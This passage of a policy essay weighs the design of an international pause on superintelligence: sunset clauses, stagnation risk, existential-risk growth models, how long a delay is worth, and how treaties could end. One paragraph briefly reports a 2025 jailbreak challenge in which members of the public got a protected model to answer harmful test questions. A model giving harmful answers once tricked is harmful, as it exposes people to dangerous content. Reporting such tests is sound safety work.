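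Dividing authority makes abuse harder but slows the response to a breakout. If three bodies must approve an action in turn and each takes a month, they use up half of a six-month response window. Governments could let one body freeze a suspicious project for a few days while the others decide whether to go further. The time limit would also reduce the damage from a mistaken freeze, provided the first body could not keep renewing it.

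Expiry dates, or sunset clauses, have a mixed record. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress gave the police and intelligence agencies new powers in the Patriot Act and set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It repeatedly extended the other two, which lapsed only in 2020. One of those two was the legal basis for collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. The public learned the extent of the collection in 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an intelligence contractor. A federal oversight board then found no case in which the phone records programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. The expiry date helped opponents win changes, but only after the leak had revealed the extent of the programme.

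An expiry date is therefore useful only with public records, which are easier to provide when inspectors monitor facilities instead of people. Plan A would put basic facts about data centres, such as the size of their training runs, in a public database. Outsiders could use it to check whether inspectors treated every company alike. A government that watched researchers could not publish what it saw without violating their privacy again, so outsiders would have much less to check.

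## Does restraint lead to stagnation, and how could it end?

A ban on one technology can leave the rest of technology almost untouched. In 1973 the United States banned civilian aircraft from flying faster than sound over land, mainly because of the noise. Airlines kept buying safer and more efficient aircraft, and the ban made no difference to medicine or computing. But it had no end date, and it lasted more than 50 years before President Trump ordered regulators to repeal it in June 2025. The ban explains only part of the stagnation in supersonic passenger flight, because high fuel costs would have held these flights back anyway.

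A ban on advanced AI would have wider effects, because people in many fields hope to use the same systems. If AI would have doubled the speed of drug discovery, then under a ban chemists and doctors would still make discoveries at the old rate. Progress would be slower than it could have been, but it would not stop. A general halt would require something more, such as an authority that could stop change everywhere.

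### How one ban might become a general halt

Nick Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as one of four kinds of existential catastrophe, alongside human extinction. His 2013 definition of existential catastrophe, quoted in Goff's *Scale and Existential Risk* (2025), covers early extinction and any permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. In permanent stagnation, people survive, perhaps comfortably, but never reach what Bostrom calls technological maturity, roughly the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. A thirty-year ban on superintelligence would not qualify as permanent stagnation, but a ban that lasted forever might if people could not reach maturity without superintelligence.

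Robin Hanson worries about the institution that would enforce such a ban. In his Overcoming Bias blog post *Will World Government Rot?*, he observes that some systems innovate and grow over time, while others rot and die. Large computer programs, for example, become harder to change as programmers patch them, until starting again is easier. Firms and empires decay too, but competitors replace them. A single world government would have no competitor, so its decay could cause everything else to decline. Hanson has also warned on the blog that the world might lock in a harmful government with little interest in improving.

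In a related argument on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan wrote that totalitarian governments last only if each generation of leaders picks successors who still believe in the system. As long as freer countries exist, he argued, future leaders have to learn about them to avoid falling behind, and what they learn can destroy their faith in the system. A world government would remove that influence.

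In a June 2025 interview with The New York Times, Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, argued that progress outside computing has been slow since about 1970, and that societies built on growth break down without it. He acknowledges the dangers of nuclear war and AI, but thinks fear of them leads people to accept a single world government with the power to stop science, which he considers the greater danger. He describes such a government in religious terms, as the rule of the Antichrist.

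These arguments are strongest against a permanent authority with broad powers and no rivals. They are weaker against an agreement in which the United States and China inspect each other's data centres, because the two countries would still compete in everything else. Hanson himself writes in Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt* that present forms of government are not capable of running the whole world, and that a world government built on them probably would not last long. The slowdown Thiel describes also happened without any global authority. If regulation caused it, that regulation was many separate national rules, and an AI treaty might avoid adding to them by covering as little as possible.

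The danger grows if a limit must keep expanding. An agreement that first covers large data centres, then research, small groups of chips and finally laptops would need the kind of policing that worries all three men. How much a limit threatens progress therefore depends partly on how long it has to last.

### A small risk adds up

Stopping is not automatically safe either. If the chance of a catastrophe is *h* each year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is

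1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

If the risk of catastrophe is a constant 0.1% a year, the total chance is about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years, and catastrophe is almost certain over a long enough period. But if the risk starts at 0.1% and falls by 1% of its value every year, the total chance stays below 10% forever. A civilisation that wants a long future therefore has to keep reducing the risk, not just hold it at a low level.

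Carlsmith uses 0.1% a year as a rough figure for the risk from dangers other than AI, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. This risk could still fall under a ban on advanced AI, because governments could cut their nuclear arsenals and biologists could develop better vaccines. It counts against the ban only to the extent that advanced AI would have reduced it faster.

### Growing out of danger

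Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use this arithmetic in *Existential Risk and Growth* to make an economic case for faster progress. In their simplest model, the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. If the world has to pass through a stage at which the risk is 0.2% a year, and this takes a century, the chance of a catastrophe during that stage is about 18%. At twice the speed, the stage takes fifty years and the chance is under 10%. If progress stops at that stage, the risk recurs every year and the chance of an eventual catastrophe approaches 100%.

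This helps only if later stages are safer. If they never become safe, catastrophe is certain at any speed. To show why they might, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a choice about safety:

yearly risk = *k* × *A*^α × *x*^β.

Here *A* is how much the economy could produce, *x* is the share of it that people consume, and *k* is a constant. People give up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by avoiding dangerous production methods. In the main illustration, α is 1 and β is 2. If output doubles and people consume all of it, the risk doubles. If they consume only 70% of the doubled output, they still consume 40% more than before, and the risk is 2 × 0.7² = 0.98 times its old level.

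Whether people give up output for safety depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. A poor society accepts the risk because it needs the output, while a rich society has less use for another car and more to lose, so it gives up a growing share of its output for safety. The yearly risk therefore rises at first and later falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a curve that economists use for inequality and pollution. In the model, long-term survival is possible only if each doubling of consumption adds less to welfare than the one before. Most economists' estimates meet this condition.

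In one simulation, the risk is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead along the same path raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. So even where moving faster improves the odds of survival in the model, a delay of a few years lowers them only slightly.

### What would reverse the result?

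The result can change if the danger comes from inventing new technology rather than from having it. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the experiments sooner makes a catastrophe come earlier but no more likely, and stopping avoids the remaining risk. If experiments are more dangerous when many happen at once, going faster adds risk.

Both kinds of danger probably exist. Suppose that at today's speed the world would face 10 points of risk from existing technology before reaching safety, and 2.5 points from new experiments. Suppose also that the risk from experiments doubles whenever their speed does. These numbers are invented, and adding the points together is an approximation:

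| Speed of progress | Risk from existing technology | Risk from new experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 20 | 1.25 | 21.25 |
| Today's | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Double | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Four times | 2.5 | 10 | 12.5 |

Doubling the speed is safest here, and going any faster increases the risk. In a December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), the safest rate stays above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk.

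In an online discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader of an early draft questioned that last condition. The reader suggested that if growth stopped for a thousand years, the yearly risk would drop almost to zero, because nobody would be inventing anything new and dangerous. That seems too hopeful while thousands of nuclear warheads remain. But people might learn to manage a fixed set of dangers even without new technology, and the model barely allows for this.

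The model is also about speeding up all technology together. Slowing one dangerous technology while vaccines and other defences continue to advance can reduce risk, even when slowing everything would increase it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies. In their model, growth makes people safer largely because richer societies regulate more strictly, so a limit on superintelligence could be one of the sacrifices for safety that the model relies on.

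Their result also assumes good policy, chosen by a single planner who weighs consumption against safety, whereas real governments compete. A comment in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* points out that fear of conquest can drive a country to build dangerous technology however rich it is. *The Economics of p(doom)*, a 2025 paper on AI and growth, notes that poor coordination could prevent the shift towards safety, and that people might settle an AI's values before they understand the danger. If rivalry keeps every government from spending on safety, faster growth just brings more dangerous technology sooner. An agreement that let rivals hold back together would make the optimistic version of the model more plausible.

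In earlier drafts, the risk depended on consumption. Harris (2023), in *Summary*, reports the philosopher David Thorstad's more basic objection that technology is the real source of danger, so consuming less would not remove it. The 2024 version makes the risk depend on technology directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers Thorstad. They still assume that enough spending can always make a more advanced world safer, which may not be true of a technology like Bostrom's "easy nukes".

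### How long is a delay worth?

Even people who accept a pause on superintelligence disagree about its length. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, in this case ordinary ageing and disease, which superintelligence might cure.

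In Bostrom's simplest comparison, people have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 years if it goes well. Building it therefore raises average life expectancy if the chance of success is above 40/1,400, or about 3%. On this measure alone, a 97% risk of killing everyone would be worth taking. Bostrom does not treat that risk as acceptable, and his later models allow for the possibility that people value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. He also considers waiting for safety research, which can be worthwhile even when the risk is much lower. For many settings of his models, the best course is to move quickly to very capable AI and then pause briefly before using it fully.

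Some readers took this as a case for racing. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who at 58 has a personal interest in longer life, called the accelerationism of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* abhorrent in present circumstances. In a forum version of the paper, Bostrom stresses that he left out how to minimise the risk to humanity's whole future, which would matter for any overall judgement. The omission is large because extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing.

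Carlsmith accepts the structure of Bostrom's argument but argues for a longer delay. Both give most weight to how much each further year of waiting reduces the danger from superintelligence, whatever the starting level. Bostrom puts the yearly risk of death for people alive today at 2.5%. Carlsmith thinks this is much too high, because about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75%. For civilisation as a whole, he uses a yearly risk of 0.1% from other catastrophes. He concludes that waiting is worthwhile as long as each year cuts the danger from superintelligence by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count.

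Suppose the danger starts at 20% and each year of safety research removes a quarter of what remains. The first year cuts it by 5 points, the second by 3.75, and so on. Treating a point of either risk as equally bad gives these results:

| Yearly cost of waiting | Years worth waiting | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points (Bostrom's death rate) | 3 | 8.4% |
| 0.75 points (Carlsmith's death rate) | 7 | 2.7% |
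| 0.1 points (other risks to civilisation) | 14 | 0.4% |

Two governments could therefore agree completely about the science and still want to end a pause eleven years apart. If research removed only 0.05 points a year, waiting would not be worthwhile on any of these measures. This is why Carlsmith criticises campaigners who would keep a pause until somebody can formally prove that AI is safe.

The harm from waiting can also change. If ordinary medicine or permitted AI reduced deaths in the meantime, a longer pause would be worthwhile. If engineered diseases became easier to make, each year of waiting would be more dangerous. These calculations also assume that superintelligence would end all the other dangers at once, which Carlsmith doubts. He thinks a wise and well-coordinated world would wait at least several years. But he believes giving up superintelligence forever would be a serious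 mistake, and he doubts that governments could enforce such a decision.

### Keeping most of the benefits

People lose less under a limit if they can still use AI that is nearly as useful as what it forbids. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed in 2025 that the world give up only systems that combine great ability, generality and autonomy. Developers would instead build "tool AI", such as a program that designs proteins on request. They would not be allowed to build one that could run a company or a research laboratory by itself.

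Carlsmith, who describes the proposal, agrees that safer kinds of AI could bring many of the same benefits, but suspects that the sacrifice would be larger than Aguirre hopes. A 2025 RAND model gives some idea of its size. In the model, the economy could grow 3.8 percentage points a year faster in an "Agent World", where AI can act for itself, than in a "Tool World" of specialised systems. If a tool economy grew by 3% a year, it would be 1.8 times its original size after twenty years, while an agent economy growing by 6.8% would be almost four times its original size. People in the tool economy would give up a lot of wealth, but their economy would still be growing steadily.

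Tool AI would still need monitoring. A company might connect several permitted tools into something that acts like an agent, and a country with excellent tools could probably build the forbidden kind of AI quickly. Carlsmith therefore thinks tools are more useful as a stage toward safe superintelligence than as a permanent substitute for it.

The AI Futures Project forecasts far more growth under Plan A. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo describes a slowdown in which output still grows by about 85% a year by 2032 or 2033, and governments cap growth at one doubling a year. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs, and the rest live partly on a dividend from AI. On this view, even AI frozen at its 2026 level would change the world over twenty years about as much as the internet did.

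These are guesses about an economy that nobody has seen, but growth a tenth as fast would still be well above the world's recent average of about 3%. The larger problem is that avoiding stagnation this way makes the limit harder to keep. The growth comes from AI close to the forbidden level, running on a rapidly increasing number of chips, and those chips would leave less time to respond if a government broke the agreement.

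### How treaties end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed agreements on warships, nuclear and biological weapons, missile defences, climate change and the ozone layer. None had criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had served its purpose. Most of their exit rules cover members that want to leave early. The START treaty of 1991, for example, ran for 15 years and let the parties extend it, but a member could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests.

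This omission matters less for weapons that governments never want to make again. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, doesn't need to say when its members may resume making anthrax weapons. But many supporters of a limit on advanced AI want to build it eventually, so they need to decide what would make that safe.

Finke assumes a ceiling on the computing power used for training, which governments would raise once some condition was met. He judges possible conditions by four standards, and these ratings are his own opinions:

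| What would relax the limit | Tracks the real danger | Easy to verify | Respects sovereignty | Has precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, unless all members agree | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A member withdraws with notice | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Experts find enough progress on safety | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No serious AI accidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
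| A joint international AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |

Expert judgement follows the danger most closely, but the experts would need a clear question. Governments could ask them for the chance that unrestricted AI would cause a catastrophe within 25 years. Some governments would disagree with the answer, or care more about unemployment than rogue AI. Governments could instead give the experts a list of technical problems that researchers must solve, like the prize problems in mathematics. Progress on a list is easier to check, but researchers might solve every problem on it and still leave an unexpected danger.

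Finke mentions a test that shows how this could happen. In 2025 Anthropic reported that testers had spent about 3,000 hours trying to trick a protected model into giving harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test questions. When the company opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded on every question within five days. If a treaty had allowed more powerful AI after the first result, governments would have relaxed the limit too soon.

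A record without accidents is also weak evidence that lifting the limit would be safe, since permitted AI might be safe only because it is less capable. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an accident deliberately.

A right to withdraw with notice reassures governments that they will not be trapped in the agreement. Finke recommends four months' notice because the fastest completed large data centre took about that long to build. If a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up, members could leave in time to stay ahead. He would drop the clause if no outside country could catch up this way.

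Advance notice can also make an honest exit less harmful. A government that leaves openly gives its rivals four months to prepare, so all of them can restart together. With the payoffs from the first table, its payoff falls from C = 3 to R = 1, so it gains nothing by leaving. But this works only if the inspectors stay and the limits remain in force until the notice period ends. North Korea expelled its inspectors before it announced its final withdrawal from the Nonproliferation Treaty.

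Finke's recommendation combines several of these options. The limits would start at once and last five years. During that time a new organisation would work out conditions for relaxing them, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

The model for this is the Vienna Convention of 1985, whose members promised to study the ozone layer before they knew what limits they wanted. They agreed on the limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke puts the limits first because AI advances too fast for governments to study the problem beforehand.

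This design is vulnerable to disagreement among members. Extending the agreement requires their consent, so a government that wanted to race could refuse and wait for the limits to expire. If the limits instead continued by default, a government that wanted a permanent ban could refuse every proposal to relax them. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could approve the next phase without the rest. This would stop a small country from blocking everyone, but it would not settle a dispute between the United States and China.

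### Approving one step at a time

Carlsmith prefers to think of a pause as ending in steps, with governments approving each new level of AI separately, as some companies already promise to do with their own models. Before each step, a developer would have to present evidence that the next system was safe enough. The limits would then continue at the new level. If a hidden project were catching up, regulators might accept somewhat weaker evidence to keep the approved projects ahead.

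Biologists once ended a pause in roughly this way. In 1974 leading researchers called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year, scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, replaced the halt with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. Regulators relaxed the rules as scientists gained experience, and by 1982 American patients could use human insulin made by bacteria. The pause was short, and the field flourished. But scientists could begin with weak bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory, and no country expected the first successful experiment to give it power over the others.

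Approval would be harder between rival governments, because foreign members of the approving body might pass on what they learned about a system. Carlsmith points out that a leak would help hidden projects as well as the declared rival, which would shorten how long the pause could safely last. The transparency-security trade-off therefore applies to ending a limit as well as enforcing it. Governments could avoid the problem by sharing all their methods, but the leading country would have to give up much of its lead.

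### Would an end date start a race?

The naval limits of the 1920s and 1930s show how countries can prepare to build new weapons once a treaty expires. Under the Washington treaty of 1922, a member had to give two years' notice to end the treaty, which could not end before the last day of 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934, the year its navy began designing the *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built. Britain ordered two new battleships in 1936 and began building both on 1 January 1937, the day after the limits expired. New START's expiry led to no such rush, at least in the first months.

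Game theory gives a reason to worry about a known final date. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, parties hold back today because they want restraint to continue tomorrow. In the last period there is no tomorrow, so each side builds. Each can foresee this, so the threat of ending the agreement has no force in the period before, and the same reasoning works back to the start. If the end is uncertain, restraint can survive. Suppose the agreement has a probability *q* of continuing after each period. The condition for keeping it becomes

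*q*δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R),

where δ is the parties' patience. With the usual payoffs the right-hand side is 0.5, so parties with a patience of 0.9 will hold back if the chance of renewal is at least 56%. If T is 41, the right-hand side is 0.95, and even certain renewal is not enough.

This unravelling does not happen when C is greater than T, although a government might still prepare to build if it expected others to race when the agreement ended.

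An end date can protect an agreement from secret cheating. In Gan's simulated pause, a follower that breaks the pause near the end doesn't have time to catch up before the leader restarts. But an end date doesn't stop legal preparation. Finke expects companies to lobby governments as the renewal decision approaches, and to spend the last months preparing if they are confident that governments will not renew the limits. The agreement might have to cover preparations too, which would be harder to verify.

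Chips make this problem much worse. If chip stocks doubled every six months during a five-year limit on training, developers would have about 1,000 times as much computing power at the end as at the beginning. At the 2.6-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI reported in November 2026, they would have about 120 times as much. Removing the limit in one day would let them use all of it at once. Kokotajlo proposes that governments destroy the data centres built since the deal if the agreement collapses, so that any new race starts from roughly the old position. That might work during a planned collapse, but a government that feared its rival would be reluctant to destroy its own computers first.

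Raising the ceiling in stages would release the computing power more slowly. If governments doubled the ceiling every six months, a thousandfold increase would take five years, and they would have ten chances to stop. A country that disliked one decision would lose only six months by waiting for the next, so it would have less reason to walk out than if a single vote decided whether to end the limits.
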